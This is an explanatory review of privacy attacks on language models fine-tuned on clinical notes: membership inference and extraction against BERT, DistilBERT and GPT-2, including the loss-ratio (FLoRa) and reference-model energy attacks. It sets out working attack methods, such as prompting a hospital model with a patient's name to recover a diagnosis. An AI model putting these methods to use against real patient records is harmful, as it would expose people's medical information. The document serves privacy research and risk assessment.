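# Black-box and white-box privacy attacks on fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2

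## The models, the attacks and the levels of access

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. Organisations usually start with a public model, called the base model, and train it further on a smaller collection of their own text, such as hospital notes, legal files or customer emails. This further training, called fine-tuning, makes the model better at the organisation's kind of language, but it also leaves traces of those texts in the model. Someone with access to the fine-tuned model may be able to work out that a certain record was among the texts, or recover some of the text itself. How much they can learn depends partly on whether they have only the model's outputs (black-box access) or the model itself with all its internal numbers (white-box access).

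### BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2

All three models are Transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the passage. The models differ mainly in what they were trained to predict.

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to fill in gaps in text. They picked 15% of the tokens in each training passage at random, replaced most of them with a mask marker, and had the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a corpus of books. The base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the large version has 24 layers and 340 million.

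*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) introduces DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. Ordinary training uses only the correct word as the target, but DistilBERT also had to match the probabilities BERT gives to every other word, which carry more information. For the missing word in "the beginning of a beautiful ...", for example, BERT puts high probability on "day" and "life" and spreads the rest over many other plausible words. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters and six layers, half as many as BERT, and its creators initialized it with a copy of every second BERT layer. It keeps 97% of BERT's score on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests.

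GPT-2 predicts each token only from the tokens before it, which makes it well suited to generating text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes four sizes of the model, all trained on about eight million web documents. The largest has 48 layers and 1,542 million parameters. The smallest has 12 layers and, according to the paper, 117 million parameters, a count that OpenAI, the model's developer, later corrected to 124 million. These models are small and old by the standards of 2026 but still in use. The *GPT-2* page on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, showed about 10.1 million downloads in a month in mid-2026.

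### Loss, attention weights and gradients

The simplest thing to ask of a model about a given text is how well it predicts that text. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens. For GPT-2 and a text of n tokens:

loss = −(1 / (n − 1)) × the sum, over every token after the first, of log p(token | tokens before it)

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. Their negative logs are 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, and the loss is the average, 1.03. If fine-tuning on that sentence raises the last probability to 0.6, the loss drops to 0.44. For BERT and DistilBERT, the average covers only the masked tokens, so a record's loss depends on which tokens the attacker masks. Training masked tokens at random, and the attacker's masks will differ from those used in training, as Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attack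 Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*. Their study is the only one that attacks all three models with both black-box and white-box access.

The gradient of the loss on a text gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. BERT has 110 million parameters, so its gradient for a single text has 110 million numbers. Training uses these gradients to correct the parameters in many small steps. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) writes each step as the current parameters θ minus the learning rate η, a small constant, times the summed gradients of a batch of training texts. Every training text has therefore pushed the parameters in its own direction, though thousands of other texts have pushed them too. A text that the model already predicts well needs little correction and tends to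 have a small gradient, which is why an attacker might look at gradients.

Attention weights are numbers that the network computes afresh for each passage, unlike the model's fixed parameters, which are also called weights. To update a token, a component called an attention head takes a weighted average over the tokens in the passage, and the attention weights are the shares in that average. In "the patient denies chest pain", a head updating "pain" might put 0.7 of its weight on "chest" and divide the remaining 0.3 among the other words. The base version of BERT has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so it produces 144 × n² attention weights for n tokens, or about 37.7 million for a passage of 512. GPT-2's heads give no weight to tokens after the one being updated.

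### Membership inference and extraction

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues describe it as a game. One party trains a model on a dataset and flips a coin. The coin flip determines whether the attacker receives a record from the dataset (a member) or a new record from the same source (a non-member). The attacker examines the model and guesses which it is. A simple strategy is to guess "member" whenever the model's loss on the record is low.

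Confirming that a person's text was in the dataset can be harmful because it can reveal private information about them. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on the notes of its HIV patients, confirming that one person's note was in the set reveals the diagnosis. But the attacker must already have a candidate text. Jagannatha and colleagues concede that their attacks are practical mainly for someone who knows part of the patient's record, such as a snippet of a note.

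Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that an inference harms privacy only if it is close to certain, and that the published attacks they reviewed do not reach that certainty against well-trained models under realistic conditions. They grant that revealing someone's membership in a sensitive dataset, such as the records of an addiction treatment programme, can itself violate privacy. Their standard of proof is sensible, but their review covers attacks on classifiers, mostly of images and tables, so it does not settle how much these attacks threaten a language model fine-tuned on one hospital's notes.

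Extraction recovers training text that the attacker did not already have in full. *Pandora's White-Box* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) describes the usual procedure. The attacker gives the model the opening of a record, collects several continuations, ranks them with a membership score and keeps the top one. The opening can be as short as two tokens, and the paper's example is a patient's name. Someone who knows only that a neighbour was treated at a hospital could type the name into the hospital's model and read off a diagnosis. This attack uses membership inference because the ranking step has to separate memorised text from fluent text the model made up.

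### What the attacker can see

The levels of access run roughly from least to most:

1. Text only. The attacker sends prompts and reads what comes back. An attack is still possible. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, prompt a model repeatedly with the first part of a document and measure how much of the real remainder turns up in its continuations.
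2. Token probabilities, or the loss that follows from them.
3. The same numbers for the base model as well. A stock phrase such as "no known drug allergies" has a low loss under any competent model, so a low loss alone proves little. A loss that fell sharply between the base model and the fine-tuned one is better evidence. Researchers call this correction calibration.
4. The full weights. The attacker can run the model privately and compute hidden states, attention weights and gradients for any text they already hold.
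5. Gradients shared during training. Several hospitals can train one model together by exchanging gradients while the notes stay at home. Anyone who sees the exchange has gradients of private text they have never read, which the holder of a finished model cannot compute.

The third level of access takes an attacker very little effort to get in practice. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) studies models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the base model and trains small add-on matrices. The add-on is useless without its base model, so the publisher normally names the base model on the download page.

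Papers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently, so comparing them by these labels is misleading. For example, Wang and colleagues and Jagannatha and colleagues class the attack that flags a record when its loss is low as black-box, while Hallinan and colleagues class it as white-box. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) counts likelihood attacks of this kind as grey-box and uses "black-box" only for access to text alone. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, avoid this ambiguity by calling text-only access "label-only black-box". Jagannatha and colleagues reserve white-box for access to the model's internals. Their usage is the most convenient for comparing BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with text-only access named separately.

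In this usage, white-box access includes black-box access. An attacker who holds the weights can compute the loss, and can ignore the attention weights and gradients if they don't help. A well-informed attacker therefore never does worse with the weights than without them, and the open question is how much the attention weights and gradients improve an attack that already uses the loss. The answer matters to a hospital choosing between publishing its model's weights and offering only a query service.

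### Measuring an attack

If an attacker tests 100 members and 100 non-members, and flags 55 of the members and 48 of the non-members, the true-positive rate (TPR) is 55% and the false-positive rate (FPR) is 48%. The difference, 7 percentage points, is the attack's advantage. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) introduced this measure and defines it equivalently as twice the accuracy minus one. The attacker here is right about 55 members and 52 non-members, or 53.5% of the 200 records, which again gives an advantage of 7%. Jagannatha and colleagues call the advantage "privacy leakage".

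The name invites a misreading. An advantage of 7 points does not mean that 7% of the records leaked out. The attacker recovered no text, having brought every record to the test, and cannot even point to seven members. What the attacker has is a list of 103 flagged records, of which 55 are members, with no way to tell them from the other 48. Outside the laboratory the list would be worse, because members are seldom half of the candidates. Jebreel and colleagues use a formula for the share of flags that are correct when a fraction p of candidates are members:

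precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

With p at 10%, which they consider generous, the example gives a precision of 11.3%, compared with the 10% chance that any candidate was a member before the attack. They ask for a precision of 95%.

An attack that flagged 7 of the 100 members and no non-members would also have an advantage of 7 points, but every flag in the test would be correct.

Advantage describes an attack at one threshold. Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker chooses the threshold above which a record is flagged as a member. The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Because it averages over every false-positive rate, including rates too high for a practical attack, it can hide a strong attack on a few people. Carlini and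 colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary attacks. Attack A is certain, and right, about 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same accuracy. By direct calculation, an attack that singles out 0.1% of members and guesses at the rest has an AUC of 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005 (the paper gives about 51%), which is barely above guessing. But if the training set held 100,000 people, the attack would identify 100 of them with certainty.

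Such an attack shows up in its TPR at low FPR, which is the share of members it catches when it may wrongly flag only a small share of non-members, say 0.1% or 0.001%. At an FPR of 0.001%, attack A catches about a hundred times as many members as guessing would.

The measure also reveals the reverse case, an attack that performs respectably on average but cannot confidently identify any members. Carlini and colleagues ran the loss attack on an image classifier, and it was 60% accurate. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, 48% were members. At an FPR of 0.1%, it identified no members. It did recognise non-members well, since the 1% of images with the highest loss were all outside the training set. Gradient attacks can fail in the same way. In *ImpMIA* (2025), an attack that scores records by the size of their gradient has a competitive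 AUC but performs poorly at low false-positive rates.

Researchers have largely moved to the stricter measure since then, and *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) uses TPR at 0.1% FPR in its comparisons. This measure requires a larger experiment. With 100 non-members, one false positive already gives an FPR of 1%, so measuring at 0.1% takes thousands of non-members. Jagannatha and colleagues (2021) reported advantage, which does not distinguish an attack that identifies a few patients with high confidence from one that does slightly better than chance on all of them.

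## The 2021 clinical-notes study of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2

Jagannatha and colleagues wrote for hospitals that have fine-tuned a language model on patient records and must decide whether to release it. HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and the EU's data-protection regulation limit what hospitals may do with the records. The researchers said that neither gave explicit guidance on leaks through a published model, so most hospitals kept such models in-house. They fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on the same clinical notes and attacked each model with and without access to its internals.

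### The notes and the fine-tuning

The notes came from three American sources.

| Source | Tokens | Admissions or notes | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 695 million | 57,000 admissions | 46,000 |
| UMass Memorial Health Care | 1.33 billion | 1,184,000 notes | 58,000 |
| Veterans Health Administration | 8.31 billion | 2,019,000 notes | 35,000 |

MIMIC-III is a publicly available database of critical-care records, and the other two sets are private. The UMass Memorial patients all had cardiovascular disease or cancer. The veterans were a random selection of patients with a hospital visit in 2020. Most experiments used MIMIC-III and the UMass notes. Because of limits on computing and data access, the team tried only the loss attack on the veterans' notes, and only against BERT.

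In each set, the researchers assigned 70% of the patients to training and 30% to testing, so a member is a text about a training patient and a non-member is a text about a test patient. Splitting by patient matters because doctors often copy passages from one note into the patient's next one. If one patient's notes were in both groups, many non-members would be near-copies of members.

The researchers trained the base version of each model for four epochs (complete passes through the training notes) at a learning rate of 0.00001. On the MIMIC-III test patients, BERT's loss fell from 3.49 before fine-tuning to 0.60 after one epoch and 0.53 after four. DistilBERT's loss fell from 0.63 after the first epoch to 0.58 after the fourth, and GPT-2's fell from 1.20 to 1.16. GPT-2's losses are higher partly because it sees only the tokens before the one it predicts. No model got worse on new patients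 as training went on, so none showed the usual sign of overfitting.

### The loss attack

The black-box attacker computes the model's loss on a text and flags the text as a member of the training set if the loss is below the mean loss on the training texts. This rule simplifies an attack by Yeom and colleagues, in which the attacker knows the distributions of losses for members and non-members and picks the more likely group. Jagannatha and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that using only the training mean worked as well.

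A threshold in the middle of the members' losses flags about half of the members, however much the model has memorised. Non-members' losses tend to be a little higher, so fewer than half of them fall below the threshold, and this difference gives the attack its advantage. An advantage of 7 percentage points would mean flagging roughly 50% of members and 43% of non-members. The attacker also has to learn the mean training loss, for example from a training log that the developer published with the model.

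### The attention attack

The 37 million or so attention weights that BERT produces for a long passage are far too many to feed to a simple classifier, so the researchers reduced them to a short summary. They began with single rows, where a row is the set of shares with which one attention head updates one token. For a row a with shares a₀, a₁ and so on, they computed what they call its concentration:

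C(a) = the sum, over every share in the row, of aᵢ × log aᵢ

If a head spreads its attention evenly over a passage of four tokens, each token gets a share of 0.25, and C = 4 × 0.25 × log 0.25 = −1.39, using natural logarithms. If a more focused head puts 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of the others, C = 0.97 × log 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 × log 0.01 = −0.03 − 0.14 = −0.17.

The focused row has the higher C. Jagannatha and colleagues instead describe C as higher when attention is diffuse than when it concentrates on a few tokens. They probably dropped a minus sign, because the negated formula is the entropy of the row, which does behave as they describe. The sign doesn't affect the attack, because the classifier learns a weight for each summary number, and if the number changes sign, so does its weight.

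The sign does matter for understanding what memorisation does to attention. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026), a newer attention attack, measures how far each row departs from an even spread. Its measure equals C(a) plus the logarithm of the row's length, so it gives 0 for the even row above and 1.22 for the focused one. In OPT-6.7B, a much larger model than BERT, texts from the original training data had consistently higher values than other texts, meaning their attention was more focused, though the difference was small in some layers.

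A text has one value of C for every token in every head. For each head, the 2021 study kept the mean, median, 5th percentile and 95th percentile of these values over the text. BERT and GPT-2 each have 144 heads, which gives 144 × 4 = 576 numbers per text. DistilBERT has half as many layers, which gives 288.

This summary is better for detecting a model's general familiarity with a text than for detecting a single memorised detail. If fine-tuning sharpened a head's attention only at a patient's surname, it would change one of the head's 512 values in a 512-token passage. The mean would move by 1/512 of that change, and the median and percentiles would hardly move.

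### The gradient attack

The gradient attack follows earlier work on other neural networks and is based on the expectation that a training text has a smaller gradient than a new one. The researchers again compressed the numbers, this time by squaring all the gradient values in a layer and adding them up. For example, gradient values of 0.3 and −0.4 give 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

For BERT this produced 202 numbers. BERT has only 12 layers in the usual sense, so "layer" must mean something smaller here. The total matches a count of BERT's separate weight matrices and bias vectors: 16 in each of the 12 layers, 5 in the part that turns tokens into vectors and 5 in the part that predicts masked words. Each number measures the size of the gradient for one matrix or vector but not its direction, so two texts that would change a matrix in opposite ways can produce the same number.

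The researchers also tried hidden states in preliminary experiments and found them less informative than attention and gradients.

Both white-box attacks pass their summary to a logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of membership. Learning the weights requires texts whose membership is already known, so the researchers trained the classifier on 20% of the members and 20% of the non-members, then measured the attack's advantage on the remaining 80%.

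### Results on single texts

Jagannatha and colleagues give the detailed results for MIMIC-III and the UMass notes only as plots, with one curve for each model and one point for each epoch, and report ranges and rankings in the text. The advantage was below 10 points for every attack, model and epoch. The white-box attacks had a higher advantage than the loss attack throughout, and the gradient attack was the strongest. GPT-2 leaked most, up to 7 points under the gradient attack, and DistilBERT leaked least on average. The researchers put the leak from smaller models at 2 points. The advantage grew on average with each epoch, though most of the improvement in test loss came in the first. The UMass notes showed the same pattern.

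It is hard to tell from the plots how large the white-box advantage was. The study gives figures comparing the two kinds of access only in its noise experiments, for models trained with clipped gradients and practically no noise. GPT-2 leaked at most 0.8 points to the black-box loss attack and 1.8 to the white-box attention attack, BERT 0.5 and 1.6, and DistilBERT 0 and 1.2. The attention attack did at least twice as well on each model, but the leakage was tiny in every case.

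Jagannatha and colleagues found that their language models leaked less than supervised classifiers and attributed the difference to overfitting. Yeom and colleagues had shown that the advantage of membership inference attacks depends on the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. This gap tends to be small for language models, which train on millions of texts. Jagannatha and colleagues still thought a leakage of 7 points was too high for medical notes. They wanted further study before anyone released such a model and suggested that clinical models should leak less than 1 point.

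Later work on clinical models gives mixed support for numbers of this size. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) ran a loss attack on Llemr, a newer question-answering model fine-tuned on hospital records. The AUC was 0.539 on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the attack correctly identified 13.3% of members. This is an advantage of 3.3 percentage points, within the range found in the 2021 study.

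Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, got a much larger advantage with nearly the same attack. Their target was ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT that other researchers had trained on MIMIC-III, and they set the threshold at the mean training loss, as in the 2021 study. Of the texts they flagged, 61.5% were members, and they caught 55.7% of all members. Since there were equal numbers of members and non-members, they must have wrongly flagged about 35% of non-members, which gives an advantage of about 21 points. On texts of 10 to 20 tokens, the advantage was only about 2 points. The training run differed from the 2021 one, and the non-members came from just 89 patients, whose notes may have been unusual by chance. It is hard to tell how much of the gap each difference explains, but the result is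 reason enough not to assume that the advantage against BERT is always below 7 points.

### Model size and masked training

Jagannatha and colleagues conclude from their ranking that smaller models leak less than larger ones, and that masked models such as BERT leak less than models that predict the next token. Each conclusion rests on very few models. DistilBERT differs from BERT in training as well as size, because it was trained to imitate BERT. GPT-2 and BERT are about the same size, but they differ in their original training text as well as in the prediction task.

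Later evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that the loss attack's AUC rose only from 0.662 on the base version of ClinicalBERT to 0.679 on the large version, though the large version of BERT has three times as many parameters. Size mattered far more in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical classifiers that work on images, electrocardiograms and health records. On a set of skin photographs, an attacker could identify about 1 patient in 10 almost perfectly from the largest model, and no one from the smallest. The largest model had also been pre-trained on 14 million everyday images, so size may not fully explain the difference.

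The researchers attribute the difference between BERT and GPT-2 to random masks, which hide part of what the model learned. Some arithmetic supports this explanation. If training masks a fresh 15% of tokens in each epoch, then over four epochs BERT predicts each token 0.6 times on average and never predicts about half of them. GPT-2 predicts every token four times, so BERT has fewer chances to memorise a particular word.

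Masking also makes the attack harder, but this part of the difference is not real protection because an attacker can work around it. One round of masking on a 512-token passage gives the attacker losses for about 77 tokens, against 511 for GPT-2, so the average is noisier. An attacker can reduce that noise by masking the same text several times and averaging the losses, as Mireshghallah and colleagues did with ten maskings per text. They reject the earlier conclusion that masked models memorise little and are more private than generative ones, and their experiments show that ClinicalBERT leaks a great deal under a stronger attack. They did not attack GPT-2, so their results don't show which of the two models would leak more under equally strong attacks.

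### Attacks on admissions and patients

An attacker is often interested in a person rather than a single text, and may hold many of that person's notes. The 2021 study tested this case by averaging the loss over all the texts from one admission or one patient and comparing the average with the same threshold as before.

Averaging the loss over each patient's texts should help the attacker a great deal. Suppose members have a mean loss of 1.00 and non-members 1.03, and single texts vary around these means with a standard deviation of 0.5. An attacker who flags texts with a loss below 1.00 then flags 50% of member texts and 47.6% of non-member texts, an advantage of 2.4 points. Averaging 100 independent texts per patient shrinks the standard deviation to 0.05. The attacker then flags 50% of member patients but only 27% of the others, an advantage of 23 points.

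Jagannatha and colleagues report that both kinds of group attack leaked more than the attack on single texts, and that averaging over patients worked better than averaging over admissions. They show the size of the gain on MIMIC-III only in plots. The difference between patients and admissions was larger for the UMass notes, where they treated each note as an admission, because a UMass patient has about 20 notes. A MIMIC-III patient has 1.2 admissions on average, so the two kinds of group are nearly the same.

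The veterans' notes are the one case with printed numbers, for the loss attack on BERT:

| Advantage in points | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on single texts | 1.27 | 1.61 | 1.89 | 2.03 |
| Attack on patients | 0.92 | 1.42 | 2.09 | 2.91 |

The attack on patients was weaker than the attack on single texts in the first two epochs and stronger in the third and fourth. The researchers nevertheless summarise these results as matching the others, with more leakage for patients than for single texts. Neither the early nor the late difference is well established, because there are few patients. With about 24,500 training patients and 10,500 test patients, an advantage measured on patients has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, and the differences at the four epochs range from 0.2 to 0.9 points.

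The small size of the patient-level advantage is more surprising. The veterans have about 237,000 tokens each, 16 times as many as the MIMIC-III patients, so averaging should have worked best for them. One likely reason is that a patient's texts are not independent. If a patient's care follows a routine, all of their notes are predictable, and averaging over them does not remove that predictability.

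The researchers suggest a related cause, which is that hospital notes contain long stretches of standard instructions and copied text, so nearly identical passages appear among members and non-members. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 378,000 family-medicine notes and prompted it with details of a patient's last visit. Template text made up 36% of the generated tokens that matched the patient's own notes. This figure covers only text the model reproduced, so it does not give the share of template text in the MIMIC-III notes.

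Jagannatha and colleagues also concede that their group attack may be too simple. Its threshold, the mean training loss, is a clear weakness because it lies in the middle of the members. Even perfect averaging would therefore flag only about half of them, and the advantage cannot rise much above 50 points. In the example above, averages over 10,000 independent texts would separate members from non-members almost completely, so a threshold halfway between the two means would catch over 99% of members and flag almost no one else.

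The same thing happened on real data when Mireshghallah and colleagues applied the mean-loss threshold to whole patients. The attack identified 49.5% of the member patients and wrongly flagged about 8% of the others. The same losses had an AUC of 0.915, so a better threshold would have identified many more members.

### Patients with rare diseases

The study also examined whether unusual patients are easier to identify. Hospitals record diagnoses with standard International Classification of Diseases codes. The researchers took the share of patients with each code as its probability. For each patient, they then multiplied together the probabilities of having each code the patient has and of lacking each code the patient does not have.

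Suppose there are only three codes, for hypertension (40% of patients), diabetes (20%) and a rare disease (0.1%). A patient with hypertension alone has a profile probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.999 = 0.32. A patient with hypertension and the rare disease has 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.00032, a thousand times less.

The researchers sorted the MIMIC-III patients into 100 buckets by the logarithm of this probability, dropped buckets with fewer than 10 patients and ran the patient-level loss attack on each of the others. After the first epoch, the attack had a higher advantage on buckets with rarer profiles for most of the models. This relationship appears only in plots.

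The measure assigns an improbable profile both to patients with a rare disease and to patients with many common diagnoses. A code that 10% of patients have makes a profile nine times less probable, so four such codes (a factor of about 6,600) outweigh a single disease that affects one patient in a thousand. Patients with many diagnoses are usually sicker and have longer records. Longer records give the model more text to learn from and the attacker more text to average, so the higher advantage may come from record length.

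The estimates for each bucket are also noisy. In a bucket of ten patients, perhaps seven of them members, the standard error of the advantage is about 35 percentage points. Finally, the attacker uses one threshold for all buckets, so the advantage in a bucket depends on where the bucket's losses lie relative to that threshold as well as on how much the model memorised.

Newer work avoids several of these problems and reaches a similar conclusion about other kinds of model. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 versions of each classifier on random halves of the patients. For each record, they could compare the models that had seen it with those that had not, which kept them from mistaking a record's difficulty for memorisation. Some patients were almost perfectly identifiable even where the attack did little better than guessing overall. In a set of emergency-department records, cancer patients'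 records were 18% more common among the 1% most at risk than in the whole set, and records of patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common. None of these were language models, but the findings make the 2021 result more plausible.

### The unequal attackers

The comparison between black-box and white-box access is less even than it appears from the ranking, because the white-box attacker had labelled texts as well as the weights. The logistic regression was trained on texts with known membership, while the black-box attacker had only the mean training loss. If the MIMIC-III notes were cut into passages of 512 tokens, the labelled 20% would come to about 190,000 known members and 80,000 known non-members. Few outsiders have such a list, and anyone who does could use it without the weights by training the same kind of classifier on token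 probabilities, for example on the mean, median and percentiles of a text's token losses. Without that attack, the study cannot separate the value of the weights from the value of the labelled examples.

A better threshold alone would have changed little for single texts. In the example with mean losses of 1.00 and 1.03, the best possible threshold also gives an advantage of 2.4 points. The loss attack was limited mainly because it used one average per text, while the white-box classifiers had hundreds of numbers.

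Part of the gradient attack's lead may come from information already in the loss. Texts with a high loss tend to have large gradients, so the 202 gradient norms partly duplicate the loss. Testing whether gradients add anything would require comparing a classifier trained on the loss alone with one trained on both the loss and the gradients. The 2021 study trained its classifiers on either attention or gradient summaries, so it supports only the conclusion that a trained classifier with gradients beats an untrained threshold on the loss.

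Neither attacker compared the fine-tuned model with its base model, although anyone could download all three base models. A reference model can help a black-box attacker a lot. Mireshghallah and colleagues corrected ClinicalBERT's losses using those of a BERT model trained on medical research texts, and identified 60.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Their advantage was about 59 points, compared with 7 for the best white-box attack in the 2021 study, though the two attacks targeted different training runs.

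The loss attack without a reference model identified 1.1% of members at the same false-positive rate, which is no better than guessing. Despite its 21-point advantage, it could not identify any members with confidence. Carlini and colleagues found that most earlier attacks perform poorly by this measure. Jagannatha and colleagues give no such figure for their gradient attack, so a hospital cannot tell from their results whether publishing the weights would expose any particular patient.

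The researchers defend their attacks mainly as a standard way to compare models and protective measures. Vakili and Dalianis (2024) give a reason for caution in *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy Preserving*. They ran a state-of-the-art membership attack on a clinical BERT model, and the results did not show the benefit of replacing personal details in the training notes with made-up ones. A hospital that relied on such an attack could wrongly conclude that removing its patients' names had not helped.

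## Membership inference from model outputs

The loss attack performs poorly partly because a text's loss depends on how predictable the text is, as well as on whether the model trained on it. In Nemecek and colleagues' test of the clinical model Llemr, for example, members had an average loss of 1.96 and non-members 2.22, but the attack's AUC was only 0.539. If the losses were roughly normally distributed, an AUC that low would mean that their standard deviation was about seven times the gap between the averages. An attacker who can remove some of this variation can do much better with the same outputs.

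### Correcting for how hard a text is

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a hospital fine-tuned its model on either of two notes. One is a routine discharge summary full of stock phrases, and the other describes a rare poisoning. The attacker computes each note's loss under the public base model and under the fine-tuned model.

| Note | In the training data? | Base loss | Fine-tuned loss | Ratio | Drop |
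|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine discharge | No | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Rare poisoning | Yes | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.60 | 1.4 |

An attacker who flags every note with a loss below 1.5 gets both wrong. Flagging notes with a ratio below 0.7 gets both right, and so does flagging notes whose loss dropped by more than 1.

Researchers use both the ratio of the losses and the drop in loss, and the two can rank texts differently. A stock phrase whose loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2 has a ratio of 0.5, so by ratio it looks more like a member than the poisoning note does, even though its loss fell by only a seventh as much.

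Calibration alone is not enough, because fine-tuning also improves predictions on texts the model never saw. In the 2021 study, BERT's loss on new patients fell from 3.49 to 0.60. An attacker therefore has to compare a text's drop in loss with the usual drop for non-members. This is especially difficult with hospital templates, because the loss on a new patient's note that follows the template can drop as much as the loss on a training note. The base model was never trained on the template, while the fine-tuned model was trained on it thousands of times.

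### The loss ratio on fine-tuned models

Wang and colleagues use the ratio in an attack they call FLoRa, short for fine-tuned loss ratio:

FLoRa(x) = loss of the fine-tuned model on x / loss of the base model on x

The attacker flags x as a member if the ratio is below a threshold. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned several Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Llama models with 7 billion parameters each. Like GPT-2, Pythia models predict the next token. The researchers trained each model for one epoch on 1,000 texts from the Pile, a large public text collection. The attacker then had to distinguish those texts from 1,000 others from the Pile.

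FLoRa detected members almost perfectly, and comparing it with the loss alone shows how much the base model contributes. Each run used 500 members and 500 non-members. On the smallest Pythia model, the loss alone had an AUC of 0.613 and FLoRa had 0.986. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the loss identified 5.0% of members and FLoRa 94.8%. The 94.8% figure is uncertain by about 16 percentage points because 1% of 500 non-members is only five texts. Results for the larger models were similar, and FLoRa identified at least 91% of their members even at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

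The researchers also tried dividing the loss by the text's compressed file size, which measures how repetitive the text is and needs no base model. On average, this worked about as well as the loss alone, and it identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. This general measure of difficulty was therefore no substitute for the base model, which is usually easy to get, as the LoRA-Leak study points out.

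Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-2, but Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) did in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, using an attack similar to FLoRa that subtracts the two losses instead of dividing them. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 separately on different public datasets, each time for three epochs on 10,000 passages of 128 tokens. The calibrated attack had an AUC between 0.773 and 0.961, but it identified only 2.0% to 14.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. On AG News, a set of news articles, it identified 2.0%, the same as an attack using the loss alone.

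Model size cannot explain why this attack did so much worse than FLoRa, because the smallest Pythia model is smaller than GPT-2. The number and length of the texts are more likely reasons. Wang and colleagues' detailed results come from models trained on 500 texts of about 440 tokens each. Each text therefore had more influence on the model than one of 10,000 would, and the attacker had more tokens to average. The learning rates and the formulas may also matter. For all these reasons, the near-perfect results may not be typical of fine-tuned models.

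### A likelihood ratio for masked models

GPT-2 computes the probability of a text by multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it. BERT has no equivalent because it predicts hidden tokens from the tokens on both sides. Multiplying its predictions would use each token both as a target and as context for predicting its neighbours.

Mireshghallah and colleagues solve this by giving each text an energy, a score that is low when the model predicts the text well. They calculate it in three steps:

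1. Mask a random 15% of the text's tokens.
2. Add up the negative log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens.
3. Repeat with new random masks and take the average.

An exact calculation would use every possible mask. A 60-token text has about 14.8 billion ways of hiding nine tokens, so the researchers used ten random masks. They then treat the model as if it assigned each text this probability:

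p(text) = e^(−energy) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(−energy) over every possible text, which is far too large to compute. But Z depends only on the model, so when the attacker compares two fixed models, it adds the same constant to every text's score and does not affect the ranking of texts. The membership score is therefore the text's energy under the target model minus its energy under a reference model. The lower this score, the more likely the text is to be a member.

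The reference model plays the same role as the base model in FLoRa, but the target need not be derived from it. Mireshghallah and colleagues mainly used PubMed-BERT, an existing model trained on about four billion words of medical research text. An ideal reference model would be trained on clinical notes, but none from the target's training set.

On ClinicalBERT, the version of BERT trained on MIMIC-III, the calibrated attack raised the AUC from 0.662 to 0.900. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it identified 79.2% of members, compared with 15.6% for the loss alone. Using the ordinary public BERT as the reference lowered the AUC only to 0.883, so the attacker doesn't need a medical model as the reference. For whole patients, the AUC was 0.992. ClinicalBERT was trained on about 1.2 million notes, so a large training set does not by itself prevent this attack.

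Longer texts were easier to attack, with an AUC of 0.900 for texts of 20 to 60 tokens and 0.830 for those of 10 to 20 tokens. Masking tokens one at a time instead of 15% of them at once raised these AUCs to 0.916 and 0.871, but requires one model run per token.

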